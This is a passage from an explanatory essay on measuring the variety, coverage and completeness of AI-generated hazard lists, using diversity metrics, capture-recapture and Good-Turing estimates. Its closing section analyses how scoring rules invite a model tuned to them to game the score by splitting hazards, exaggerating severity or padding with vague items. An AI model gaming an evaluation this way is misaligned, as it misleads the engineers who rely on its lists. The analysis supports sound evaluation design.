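Comparing every pair in a list of fifty takes 1,225 judgements, so evaluators usually automate the work. The method that needs the least computation compares words. *Self-BLEU*, which *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses for short stories, measures how many words and phrases a model's answers share. This fails for hazards because sentences with opposite meanings can differ by one word, as with the nurse and the unlocked box. Sentences that describe the same hazard can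 also have no important words in common, such as "the battery catches fire" and "a lithium cell ignites".

Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can match some paraphrases, but wording still affects them. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared ideas for fitness products. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of 0.37, while a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, mainly because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. No similarity cut-off would merge the first pair and keep the second separate. The gap in variety between people and a model also looked two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as when measured by comparing categories.

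Another weakness of average distance between items is that irrelevant items increase it. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, studied a test that asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible and scores the distances between their embeddings. A simple algorithm that picks words by distance scored 94.1, against averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. Adding an irrelevant hazard, such as a meteorite strike, could raise a hazard list's score in the same way, so raters need to remove invalid items before anyone measures distance.

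Software can also be trained on human judgements to detect repeats. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different, trained a small model on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. It matched human judgement better than word overlap or embeddings did. They report its accuracy as 79% in the main text but 71% in an appendix. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports 78% for a similar classifier trained on the same labels, and found that GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse when simply asked whether two answers matched. Those two models are old, so this is weak evidence against using a current model as the judge.

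A classifier that is accurate on pairs can still miscount a long list, because errors accumulate as the list grows. In NoveltyBench's procedure, the classifier compares each new answer with one random member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none do. Suppose the classifier wrongly matches 5% of different pairs, independently each time. Ten different hazards would end up in about eight groups, but fifty would end up in only about 25, because later items face many more comparisons. Missing true matches distorts the count much less. If the classifier misses 20% of them, fifty wordings of one hazard end up in about three groups. The procedure is therefore good at catching padding, but it can badly undercount a long list of distinct hazards. An evaluator could reduce the undercount by having a person check the proposed merges.

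LLM judges need an equally exact standard. *Priced Guidance* (2026) tests whether models can come up with the ideas of later research papers, using GPT-5.5 as a judge with two standards. The looser standard requires an idea to match the paper's research direction and type of contribution. The stricter one also requires it to match the central object and defining mechanism, but not names or minor details. By default the strict judge gets three tries and one pass is enough, so a false match becomes more likely with each try, as false alarms do in red teaming. A majority vote would be safer for merging hazards.

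*More of the same?* (2026), a study of originality in scientific papers, first has a model reduce each passage to its main idea in at most 20 words. A classifier then compares only these summaries. It labels two ideas "same" if they are nearly equivalent and "similar" if they share a specific central claim, not just a subject. The method would suit failure scenarios, since a summary of the cause, failure and consequence removes the decorative details that make repeats look different. An evaluator could then report two counts, one after merging only the "same" items and another after merging the "similar" ones too. If a generator leads on only one count, its lead depends on the merging rule.

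### A score that gives repeats zero

NoveltyBench consists of 1,100 prompts with many possible answers, such as a request for a riddle or for a capital city in Africa. The researchers asked each model for ten separate answers to every prompt. Their first measure is the distinct count, meaning the number of groups among the ten. Their second, called utility, also considers quality and order:

utilityₖ = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ, summed from i = 1 to k

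Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10, as rated by a model trained to predict human preferences. The term newᵢ is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 if it is a repeat. The patience p is the chance that a user who has read one answer will ask for another, which the researchers set at 0.8. The fraction at the front keeps the maximum at 10.

Suppose a model gives four hazards with ratings of 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the second repeats the first. The weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, which add up to 2.952. The distinct count is 3, and the utility is

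(8 + 0 + 0.64 × 6 + 0.512 × 5) / 2.952 = 4.9

Without the penalty for repeating, the score would be 6.8. If the repeat came last, the score would be 5.4, because the other two hazards would each move up one place.

The discount removes most of the reward for length, since the answers after the twentieth together carry only about 1% of the weight. But it suits a casual reader better than a safety engineer. A fatal overdose at number 43 on a list of fifty would add less than a thousandth of a point. For an engineer who will read the whole list, p should be close to 1, which makes utility roughly the average rating with every repeat counted as zero. Like any average, though, this score falls when somebody adds a useful but below-average hazard.

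The results from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how far the two measures can diverge.

| Model | Distinct count (of 10) | Utility (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama model had the most distinct answers of the twenty models tested, but its utility implies that their quality averaged at most about 4 out of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility was little better than the 2.2 a model would get for giving one perfect answer ten times. NoveltyBench's *Leaderboard* shows the same utilities as the paper, but every model's distinct count is exactly 1 higher. The paper's counts seem to be right. A December 2025 rerun of GPT-4o mini on Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a public version of the test, gave 2.62 distinct answers, compared with 2.65 in the paper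 and 3.65 on the leaderboard.

Later studies mostly use the benchmark to test ways of making models more varied. In *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models build on material from searches for random words. This raised the distinct count from 2.65 to 3.41 for GPT-4o mini, and from 7.35 to 7.67 for a Llama 3.1 model trained for variety. They give no utilities for these models, so the answers may have become better or worse. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) report both distinct count and utility for DeepSeek-R1 on the benchmark's 100 hand-written prompts. The model gave the most distinct answers (6.19) when it first wrote a random string and used it to choose an answer. A higher randomness setting gave fewer distinct answers (5.57) but slightly higher utility (6.03 against 5.92).

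DeepSeek's distinct count of 6.19 comes from eight answers per prompt and Llama's 6.74 from ten, so the two are not comparable. Dividing each count by the number of answers, as *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) does, would give 0.77 and 0.67, but these shares aren't comparable either. The share tends to fall as a model gives more answers, because later answers are more likely to repeat earlier ones.

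Newer work on other tests suggests that leading models still tend to give the expected answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word choices and measured how unusual each answer was among the other models' answers. An answer that half the models give scores 1 bit, and one that a quarter give scores 2. Small open models averaged 2.33 bits and leading American models 1.54, with the GPT-6 models between 1.37 and 1.60. Much of the gap came from randomness in how the small models pick words, and the gap shrank when they always gave their most likely answer.

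### One list or many?

These findings don't show that a modern model will repeat itself within a hazard list, because NoveltyBench's ten answers come from separate conversations, whereas a model writing a list can see what it has already written. When Zhang and colleagues let three models see their earlier answers and asked for a different one each time, the models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also notes that the benchmark's simple prompts often produce short answers with little room to vary, so its results may not carry over to paragraph-long failure scenarios.

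Deng and colleagues measured variety within lists separately from variety between lists. They had 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o each propose ten fitness products. Each idea had one category on each of three dimensions, so any set of ideas covered at least three categories. Within a list, people and the model reached new categories at almost the same rate, about one per idea. But ideas differed more from person to person than from session to session. The first ideas from ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten sessions of GPT-4o and 4.2 for ten sessions of the newer GPT-5.6.

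Schapiro and colleagues found a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the test of ten unrelated nouns, but 39 of its 40 lists contained the word "quasar". Pooling the hazards from ten runs of one model is therefore likely to yield fewer categories than pooling those from ten human analysts, even if each of the model's lists looks broad.

### How evenly is a list spread?

Coverage treats a category with one item the same as a category with thirty. Two common measures also take account of how the items are distributed. If pⱼ is the share of items in category j, Shannon entropy is

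H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

and the Gini–Simpson index is

G = 1 − Σ pⱼ²

Entropy is highest when every category has the same number of items. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two items picked at random, with the first put back before the second pick, belong to different categories. The next example uses three lists, each with twelve valid hazards for the ward robot.

| Items in each of the six categories | Share reached | Entropy (bits) | Gini–Simpson |
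|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 100% | 2.58 | 0.83 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 |
| 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 1.58 | 0.67 |

The measures rank the last two lists differently. Entropy gives more weight to rare categories, so the lopsided list scores higher because it covers all six. The list that misses three categories scores higher on the Gini–Simpson index, which depends mostly on the largest categories. A safety officer should prefer the lopsided list, because a single item about theft is enough to start a discussion of locks.

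Evenness is also a questionable aim, since a robot that drives through crowded corridors may well have more ways to collide than to spoil medicines. If an analyst adds seven valid collision hazards to the first list, its entropy drops from 2.58 to 2.22 bits even though the analysis has improved. Entropy also still depends on length, because a list of five items can never exceed 2.32 bits. Both measures are more useful for spotting a model that keeps returning to one theme than for ranking analyses.

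### Comparing samples of equal size

Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare the number of species in two forests after catching 50 insects in one and 500 in the other. Their solution, rarefaction, is to calculate how many species a random sample of 50 from the larger catch would contain. For a list of N items with Nⱼ in category j, the expected number of categories in a random sample of m items is

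E(categories in m) = Σ [1 − C(N − Nⱼ, m) / C(N, m)]

Each term is the pass@k formula from the previous section, with a category in place of a coding task.

Suppose the fifty-item list has 20 collisions, 12 delays, 8 obstructions, 5 wrong medicines, 3 thefts and 2 cases of spoilage. A random sample of five items has a 93% chance of including at least one collision and a 19% chance of including at least one case of spoilage. The chances for all six categories add up to an average of 3.2 categories per sample, compared with 3 for the short list, so the long list's lead of six categories to three came almost entirely from its length. A random sample of twenty would cover 5.4 categories on average, so the other thirty items add 0.6.

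Deng and colleagues compared equal numbers of ideas from people and GPT-4o by repeatedly drawing ten people or ten model sessions, which gave 100 ideas each time. On average, people's ideas covered 26.3 of 28 categories and GPT-4o's covered 18.8. Drawing whole lists kept any repetition within a list, which drawing single ideas from the full pool would have diluted.

Rarefaction measures range per item, so it doesn't fully credit the long list for covering six categories, even though the hospital benefits from all of them. Because it samples items at random, it also ignores their order. If a model writes all its collision hazards first, its first five items cover one category, not the 3.2 that rarefaction estimates. An evaluator who wants to know what a busy reader would see should count the categories in the first five items. Rarefaction can only estimate coverage for shorter lists, so it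 can't show how many categories the short list would have reached with fifty items. It also can't identify hazards missing from both lists, which the next section covers.

### Who draws up the categories?

All these measures depend on the categories, and the generator should not choose its own, for the same reason that it should not rate the severity of its own items. Experts can set the categories in advance, perhaps from a standard or past accidents, or the evaluator can derive them from the lists. Deng and colleagues had a Claude model label every idea and combine the labels into 21 categories. The researchers then checked for categories that overlapped or mixed different concepts, and ended up with 28 categories on three dimensions. GPT-4o sorted all the ideas again, and a Gemini model repeated the sorting as a check.

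Deriving categories from the lists leaves out any hazard that no generator mentioned, so a list can reach full coverage without it. That is a serious flaw in safety work, although the method works well for fitness products, where nobody is hurt if a type of product is missing. Experts' categories can have gaps too, but they don't depend on what the models wrote.

The width of the categories also changes the score. Grajzel and colleagues give the example of a category for all animals and a narrower one for mammals. If one category covers everything, every list scores 1, and if every item has its own category, the score equals the length of the list. In Deng and colleagues' full results, the gap between people and GPT-4o was larger with narrower categories. The 99 people covered all 28 single categories and GPT-4o covered 23. Of the 810 possible combinations of one category from each dimension,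 the people covered 208 and GPT-4o covered 89.

It is sensible to group hazards by the safeguards they call for. "Collision" may be too wide a category if bumping into a patient and hitting a glass door need different sensors. Evaluators could calculate coverage with both wider and narrower categories, and treat a ranking as firm only if it holds for both. They also need a rule for items that fit two categories. A robot that blocks a corridor and holds up a resuscitation team is both an obstruction and a delay. If that item earned a point in each category, a generator could raise its score by writing longer items.

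Some hazards don't fit any of the six categories. A battery fire is plainly a hazard for the ward robot, but a list gets no credit for including it and can score 100% without it. An "other" category helps only a little, because a list that names both a fire and a leak of patient data would get only one point for the two. Giving each "other" item its own point would reward lists for including odd ones. It is better to have raters check whether these items are valid, add categories for the valid ones and then score every list again.

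To compare what red teams found, evaluators also need to categorize the failures rather than the prompts. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) measures the variety of prompts with a diversity score and embedding distances. These are reasonable measures of how widely a red team searched, but a hundred very different prompts can all expose the same fault.

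## How can an evaluator estimate what a list has missed?

An evaluator can only tell what a list is missing by comparing it with something else, usually a reference list that experts wrote for the same system.

Suppose safety engineers list 20 hazards for the ward robot and a model lists 30, with 15 in common. Measured against the engineers' list, the model's recall (the share of their hazards it found) is 15/20, or 75%, and its precision (the share of its own items that match theirs) is 15/30, or 50%. The model's other 15 items all count as errors, even if some are real hazards that the engineers overlooked, which are the ones people most need from the model. If only the model listed a battery fire, that item would lower its precision as much as listing the theft of morphine when the robot carries none.

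To fix this, experts can review every unmatched item and add the valid ones to the reference. If they accept 6 of the 15 unmatched items, the reference grows to 26 hazards. The model's recall rises to 21/26, or 81%, and its precision to 21/30, or 70%. A second model that found 16 of the original 20 hazards and none of the 6 new ones drops from 80% recall to 62%, and from first place to second. For a fair comparison, experts must review the unmatched items of every generator, preferably without knowing which one wrote them. With thousands of scenarios, as in the study by La Malfa and colleagues, experts can review only a sample.

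Even a repaired reference contains only the hazards that somebody thought of. If the robot really has 40 hazards, the first model found 21 of them, or 53%. Recall measured against a reference is therefore usually too high.

Researchers who study how easy software is to use have the same problem, because their methods also produce lists of problems, some of them spurious. Hartson, Andre and Williges (2003), in *Criteria For Evaluating Usability Evaluation Methods*, set out three measures:

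thoroughness = real problems found / real problems that exist

validity = real problems found / all problems reported

effectiveness = thoroughness × validity

Thoroughness is recall and validity is precision, applied to a whole list. Effectiveness is their product, which for the model after the repair is 0.81 × 0.70, or 0.57. The product can hide a large difference between lists. A list with a thoroughness of 0.9 and a validity of 0.1 scores 0.09, and so does one with 0.3 for both, although the first includes three times as many real hazards. Their F1 scores differ (0.18 and 0.30), but the second list scores higher, which is the wrong ranking if a missed hazard matters much more than a spurious one. Reporting thoroughness and validity separately is safer.

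Usability researchers often get their list of real problems by watching people use the product in a laboratory. A hospital can't test a robot by letting it deliver the wrong medicines to patients, so its evaluators need other ways to find out what a list of hazards has missed.

### Planted hazards

An evaluator can plant known hazards and check how many the generator lists. For example, she could edit the robot's description so that the robot unlocks its boxes on arrival without checking the floor, then see whether the generator lists that hazard. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea to Mills, who in 1972 proposed adding artificial bugs to a program before testing it. If testers find 8 of 10 planted bugs and 24 real ones, they have presumably found 80% of the real bugs too. The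 program would then have 24/0.8 = 30 real bugs, with 6 still to find.

This assumes that planted and real bugs are equally hard to find, but critics of the method argued that planted ones are much easier. If the testers found 80% of the planted bugs but only 40% of the real ones, the program has 60 real bugs and they missed 36. So a generator that overlooks planted hazards is clearly inadequate, but one that finds them all may still miss many real ones. For their own tests, Briand and colleagues used documents in which experimenters had reinserted mistakes that people had actually made. For a robot, the equivalent would be flaws from earlier designs or from recalls of similar machines.

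Planting errors can also test the people who review a list. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports that its researchers falsified some of their risk estimates and gave them to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to three of the false estimates, and the paper concludes that the review process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity. This is weak evidence, because a reviewer who notices only half of such errors would catch three in a row one time in eight.

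### Do the hazards match real incidents?

An evaluator can compare a list with incident records, which don't depend on what anyone imagined might go wrong. Morozumi and Hayashi, in a paper for the *20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems* (2025), tested 23 language models on CrossConnect, an AI system that had paired up 28 participants in a project for a television broadcaster. Each model wrote 25 risk scenarios in each of three runs, for a total of 1,725. One expert counted a scenario as a hit if it matched an incident in the project's records, and as unusable if it contradicted the system's description, was too abstract to act on or described a general IT risk.

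| Model | Hits | Plausible, no matching incident | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick Turbo | 58.2% | 41.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 40.0% | 12.0% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 37.3% | 60.0% | 2.7% |
| o4-mini | 9.3% | 40.0% | 50.7% |

The hit rate is a kind of precision, so a model that described the same bug 25 times would score 100% even if it missed every other incident. To measure recall, the expert would have to count how many of the recorded incidents each model described at least once.

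Vague scenarios also match more easily. The example given of a hit by the top model was a statement that the matching algorithm had a bug and gave unexpected results, which would fit many software faults. The line between usable and unusable scenarios seems blurred too. The expert rejected a scenario in which an intruder steals data through the developer's home Wi-Fi, but accepted one in which malware infects the developer's home computer. The same expert rated 173 scenarios again three months later and the ratings hardly changed, which is good evidence of consistency, but a second expert might have drawn the line elsewhere.

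Mascia and colleagues compared generated aviation hazards with 1,993 incident reports that they had kept out of the models' examples and training. For each scenario, they found the report that shared the most factors with it, such as the weather, the phase of flight and the failed component. The Jaccard distance between them is 0 if the two sets of factors are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The setup they chose as best averaged 0.54. At that distance, a scenario and a report with ten factors each would share about six. Another setup averaged 0.44, but only 5 of its 200 outputs were valid enough to count.

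This test doesn't measure recall either, because a generator that described the same common incident repeatedly would stay close to the records. Reversing the comparison, by matching each report to its nearest scenario, would show which incidents the generator missed. Mascia and colleagues call their measure conservative because a scenario far from every report may still be plausible.

Both studies have a more serious bias because rare catastrophes seldom appear in their records. Suppose a hospital group runs 20 robots for a year. If each robot blocks a corridor once a month, the records will contain about 240 blockages. A fatal mix-up that happens once in 1,000 robot-years has only a 2% chance of appearing. CrossConnect's records cover a single small project. The aviation reports are voluntary, and crews killed in a crash can't file them. Mascia and colleagues also left out the data fields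 for a second aircraft, partly because incidents involving several aircraft are rare, so their factors can't fully describe a mid-air collision.

A match with a real incident is good evidence for an item, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. Evaluators should prefer incidents that happened after the model's training ended, because the model may have read public reports of earlier ones.

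### Estimating the total from overlap

Biologists estimate the number of animals in a forest by catching some, marking them, releasing them and setting the traps again. If many animals in the second catch are marked, the population is probably small. The same reasoning works when two generators analyse the robot independently. Each hazard that both find counts as a recapture.

Suppose the first generator finds 30 distinct valid hazards, the second finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second generator found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the hazards that exist, its 24 hazards are 40% of the total, which must be 60. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ hazards that share m,

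estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The two generators found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 hazards between them, which leaves about 18 unseen.

With lists this short, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. A common variant, the Chapman formula, adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end, so that it still gives an answer when the lists share nothing:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 31 × 25 / 13 − 1 = 58.6

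The estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 16 either way, so there could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 unseen hazards.

Similar generators cause a worse problem, because their lists overlap too much. Suppose the robot has 60 hazards, but two models trained on much the same text both list 20 of the same hazards instead of 12. The formula then gives 30 × 24 / 20 = 36. The models found 34 between them, so the evaluator would conclude that only 2 are missing when 26 are. Two runs of the same model would probably overlap even more.

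Generators can overlap too much even if they have nothing in common, because some hazards are easier to think of than others. Suppose 30 of the 60 hazards are obvious and 30 are obscure. Each generator has an 80% chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average each finds 27, and they share 19.5, nearly all of them obvious. The estimated total is 27 × 27 / 19.5, or about 37. If two generators find the same hazards easy and the same ones hard, then in long lists

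estimate / true total = 1 / (1 + CV²)

where CV is the standard deviation of the chances of finding each hazard, divided by their mean. Hazards that neither generator could ever think of have no effect on the estimate at all.

Other faults push the estimate up. If one generator looks only at mechanical parts and the other only at staff, their lists may share almost nothing, and the formula will give an enormous total. Spurious items also inflate the estimate, because they make a list longer but rarely appear on both. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It compares a simple text search with a complete index of which parts of the proof used which others. The search had a precision of 81.8%, and the overlap formula put the number of uses between files at 1.22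 times the true figure. When one of the two lists is complete and correct, the estimate always equals the true total divided by the other list's precision.

If both hazard lists contain spurious items, their effects on the estimate multiply. Adding 10 spurious items to the first list and 8 to the second, with none in common, lowers each list's precision to 75% and raises the estimated total from 60 to 107. Raters should therefore remove invalid items first, then match hazards carefully across lists (the previous section covers merging). If they miss 3 of the 12 matches, the estimated number of unseen hazards rises from 18 to 35, and if they add 3 false matches, it falls to 9.

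Planted hazards can help to correct for similarity between models. Suppose two models each find 10 of 20 planted hazards. If the models were independent, they would have about 5 of these in common. If they have 8 in common, they overlap 1.6 times as much as independent models would. Dividing the 12 real matches by 1.6 gives 7.5, which raises the estimated total from 60 to 96. This correction works only to the extent that the planted hazards resemble real ones, but it is probably better than assuming that two language models are independent.

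### How well did this work in software inspection?

In a software inspection, several people separately read a document or a program and list its defects. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used the overlap between these lists to estimate how many defects the inspectors missed. The first researchers to use this method didn't know the true number, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

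Briand and colleagues tested these estimates using results from professionals at a NASA centre who had read requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects. They formed every possible team of two or more from each document's readers, estimated the number of defects from the overlap between its members' findings, and compared that estimate with the true number. The table gives the median errors of three estimators for small teams.

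| What the estimator allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences between defects or inspectors | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors differ in skill | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ in difficulty (the jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

The estimates were mostly too low. The formula n₁ × n₂ / m belongs in the second row. If the ward robot's estimate of 60 were 45% too low, the true total would be about 109, and the two generators would have missed 67 hazards instead of the estimated 18.

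The jackknife adds to the number of hazards found a fraction of those that only one inspector found. In its simplest form, for k inspectors,

estimated total = distinct hazards found + (k − 1)/k × hazards that only one inspector found

For the two generators, this gives 42 + ½ × 30 = 57. With two inspectors, the jackknife can add at most half the number they found, which helps explain why it did worst in that column. It improved quickly with larger teams, and Briand and colleagues recommend it for four or more experienced inspectors. Some other estimators were less biased, but their estimates were occasionally far too high.

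Briand and colleagues found that multiplying every estimate by a fixed factor doesn't correct the bias for small teams. A factor of 2 also doubles the random errors, and the right factor differed from one document to another. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had more success splitting the defects into groups before estimating, so that the defects in each group were more similar in difficulty. One version improved the estimates but left them too low, and another made them too high.

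Asking inspectors to estimate what share of the defects they found may work well. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which these estimates had a median error of zero. They still wanted an objective method, because nobody can check how a person arrived at such a figure. A language model's estimate of how complete its list is would need testing before anyone relied on it.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife but that practical experience with the estimates was lacking. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) considered tests on naturally occurring defects essential before anyone used the estimates in real development.

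The recommendation to use four inspectors was also based on people who each read alone, and four runs of one model are a poor substitute for them. Combining human analysts, models from different developers, and different methods, such as HAZOP and STPA, should give more trustworthy estimates.

### When to stop asking for more

A model can always produce another batch of hazards, so an evaluator also needs to know when the next one is no longer worth reading. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) addresses a similar problem in crowdtesting, where many online workers test software. Its system, ISENSE, treats successive samples of bug reports as captures and uses their overlap to predict the total number of bugs, which helps managers run the testing.

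The Good–Turing estimate answers a narrower question, the chance that the next item will be new. Alan Turing developed it while working to break the Enigma code during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953:

chance that the next item is new ≈ f₁ / N

Here N is the number of items so far, including repeats, and f₁ is the number of different hazards that have come up exactly once. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) gives a simple justification for the estimate. If an evaluator removes one item from the collection at random, that item is new to the rest only if its hazard appears nowhere else, and the share of such items is f₁/N.

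Suppose a model analyses the ward robot in ten separate conversations and lists 20 hazards each time. Of the 200 items, 10 are hazards that appear in only one list. The chance that the next item is new is 10/200, or 5%, so an eleventh list of 20 should contain about one new hazard. At two minutes per item, an engineer would read for 40 minutes to find it. An evaluator can decide when to stop by weighing that time against the value of finding one more hazard, which is far higher for a machine that carries medicines than for one that carries laundry.

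The Good–Turing formula fails on a single list. If a model avoids repeating itself, every hazard on its list appears once, so the estimated chance that the next hazard is new is 100%, however few remain. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) describes a case where the formula gives an underestimate instead, a sequence in which every symbol appears at least twice in a row. If runs average three symbols and there are many possible symbols, the chance that the next symbol is new is about one in three. But only the first and last symbols observed can appear just once, because their runs may be cut off, so after 100 symbols the estimate is at most 2%. The same would happen if a model always listed each hazard twice in a row, first by its cause and then by its consequence.

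Counting conversations instead of items avoids both problems. If 10 hazards each appeared in exactly one of ten conversations, the next conversation should add about one new hazard (10 hazards divided by 10 conversations). The items within a list can then depend on each other, as long as the conversations are separate and use the same prompt.

The estimate is also imprecise for small collections. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an upper limit on its error that holds with 95% confidence when the items are independent. The limit is 36 percentage points for 200 items, and reducing it to 5 points takes more than 10,000 items. Typical errors are much smaller than the limit, but an engineer shouldn't treat the difference between estimates of 5% and 3% as meaningful.

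An extension of the formula predicts how many new hazards a longer search would find. Let t be the number of extra conversations divided by the number so far, and let fₛ be the number of hazards that appeared in exactly s conversations. The version in *UCS* (2026) is

new hazards = t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − t⁴·f₄ + …

Suppose that across ten conversations, 10 hazards appeared in just one, 8 in two, 5 in three and 3 in four. For five more conversations, t (the ratio of new conversations to old) is 0.5, and the estimate is 5 − 2 + 0.6 − 0.2, or between 3 and 4 new hazards. For fifty more, t is 5, and the estimate is 50 − 200 + 625 − 1,875, or −1,400 hazards, which is impossible. Researchers therefore use smoothed versions of the formula to predict further ahead. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) used one to estimate how many mathematical theorems language models could state but haven't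 yet. Its experiments used 100,000 samples, a number few hazard analyses will ever reach.

All these forecasts predict only what the same generator will produce next. If a model never lists the lift, it will still eventually stop producing new hazards, and the Good–Turing estimate will approach zero with the lift still missing. At that point, half an hour with a nurse who has shared a lift with the robot is likely to add more to the list than another ten runs.

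## What does each scoring rule encourage producers to do?

People who know how an evaluator will score their list can write it to suit the rule. A developer can make a language model's lists suit the rule by changing the model's prompt, filtering its output or training it on the score. We can predict a rule's effect by assuming that a producer has many possible items, can roughly estimate how good each one is, and submits the ones with the highest expected score.

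### When is an item worth submitting?

Under a total score, a generator should submit every item it can produce, as long as invalid items don't lower the total, because even an item that is probably wrong might earn points. Splitting one hazard into several items also raises the total. "The robot leaves the lift on the wrong floor" might earn 8 points as a single item, but five versions, one for each floor, would earn 35 points even if raters gave each only a 7. An evaluator can remove this gain by merging repeats before scoring, but the generator still isn't penalized for splitting.

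A penalty for invalid items gives the generator a reason to be selective. Let a valid item gain g points and an invalid one lose c points, and let p be the chance that an item is valid. On average, submitting it earns

p × g − (1 − p) × c

which is above zero only if

p > c / (g + c)

If a valid item gains 1 point and an invalid one loses 1, the generator should submit only items that are more than 50% likely to be valid. If an invalid item loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 75%.

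Suppose a model has 50 candidate hazards for the ward robot. Ten have a 90% chance of being valid, twenty have a 60% chance, and twenty have a 20% chance.

| Loss for an invalid item (gain = 1) | Threshold | Items submitted | Expected valid | Expected invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 3 | 75% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Raising the loss from 0 to 3 removes 24 spurious items and 16 real hazards from the engineer's list. At two minutes per item, she saves 80 minutes of reading, or five minutes for each real hazard removed, a trade few safety engineers would accept.

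The right penalty depends on what a real hazard is worth. If an item takes r minutes to read, and learning about a real hazard is worth v minutes of the engineer's time, she should want to see any item for which p is greater than r/v. The generator's threshold matches hers if

c = g × r / (v − r)

If each item takes two minutes to read and a real hazard is worth an hour, a spurious item should lose only about 0.03 points for every point a real hazard gains. A loss of 1 point would be right if a real hazard were worth just four minutes. Spurious items can waste more than reading time, for example when a team builds a safeguard against one, which would justify a larger penalty.

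Any penalty also relies on the generator's estimate of how likely each item is to be valid. A model that estimates 80% for each item will submit them all, because 80% exceeds the 75% threshold. If only half are valid, it will lose an average of one point per item, and the engineer will still have to read them all.

### What do the other rules reward?

An average score encourages producers to list only their highest-rated item. The short list for the ward robot has ratings of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, so cutting all but the first item would raise its average from 7.0 to 9.0. Setting a minimum length only partly fixes this, because the generator can reach it by rewording its best hazard.

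A best-of-k score without a cap on the number of items rewards wild guesses. Suppose a safe item always gets a 6, while a wild one has a 10% chance of a 10 and otherwise gets 0. A wild item earns 1 point on average. But if only the best item counts, twenty wild items earn an average of 8.8, since there is an 88% chance that at least one gets the 10. This encourages the generator to choose items whose quality varies a lot and submit as many as it can.

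With these numbers, a cap of eight items or fewer makes the safe items the better choice. The cap also makes selection worth the effort. A model can draft a hundred hazards, check them and submit only the best three, so the model does the sorting instead of the engineer. The benefit depends on how well the model can judge its own items.

Coverage encourages producers to write one short, vague item per category. A list of six short statements, such as "the robot hits someone" and "the medicine arrives late", would cover all six of the ward robot's categories. A second, more detailed collision hazard would add nothing to the score. Vague items are also safest, because a rater can hardly call "the robot hits someone" impossible, while a precise account of how it happens might contain a mistake.

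Weighting items by severity encourages producers to exaggerate consequences. For example, a producer might change "the robot blocks a corridor" to "the robot blocks a resuscitation team and a patient dies". Raters would find the second version hard to reject as false, because a hazard only has to lead to harm in the worst-case surroundings. Suppose a minor hazard scores 1 point, a fatal one scores 10, and an exaggerated item scores 0 if the rater recognizes the exaggeration. Presenting a minor hazard as fatal then raises the expected score if it succeeds more than one time in ten.

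A novelty score gives little credit for obvious hazards such as a battery fire. If the evaluator averages novelty points across the list, a generator scores higher by leaving the fire out.

### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, an organisation pays outsiders to report security flaws in its software. It usually pays for each valid report and charges nothing for invalid ones, so it works much like a total score without a penalty.

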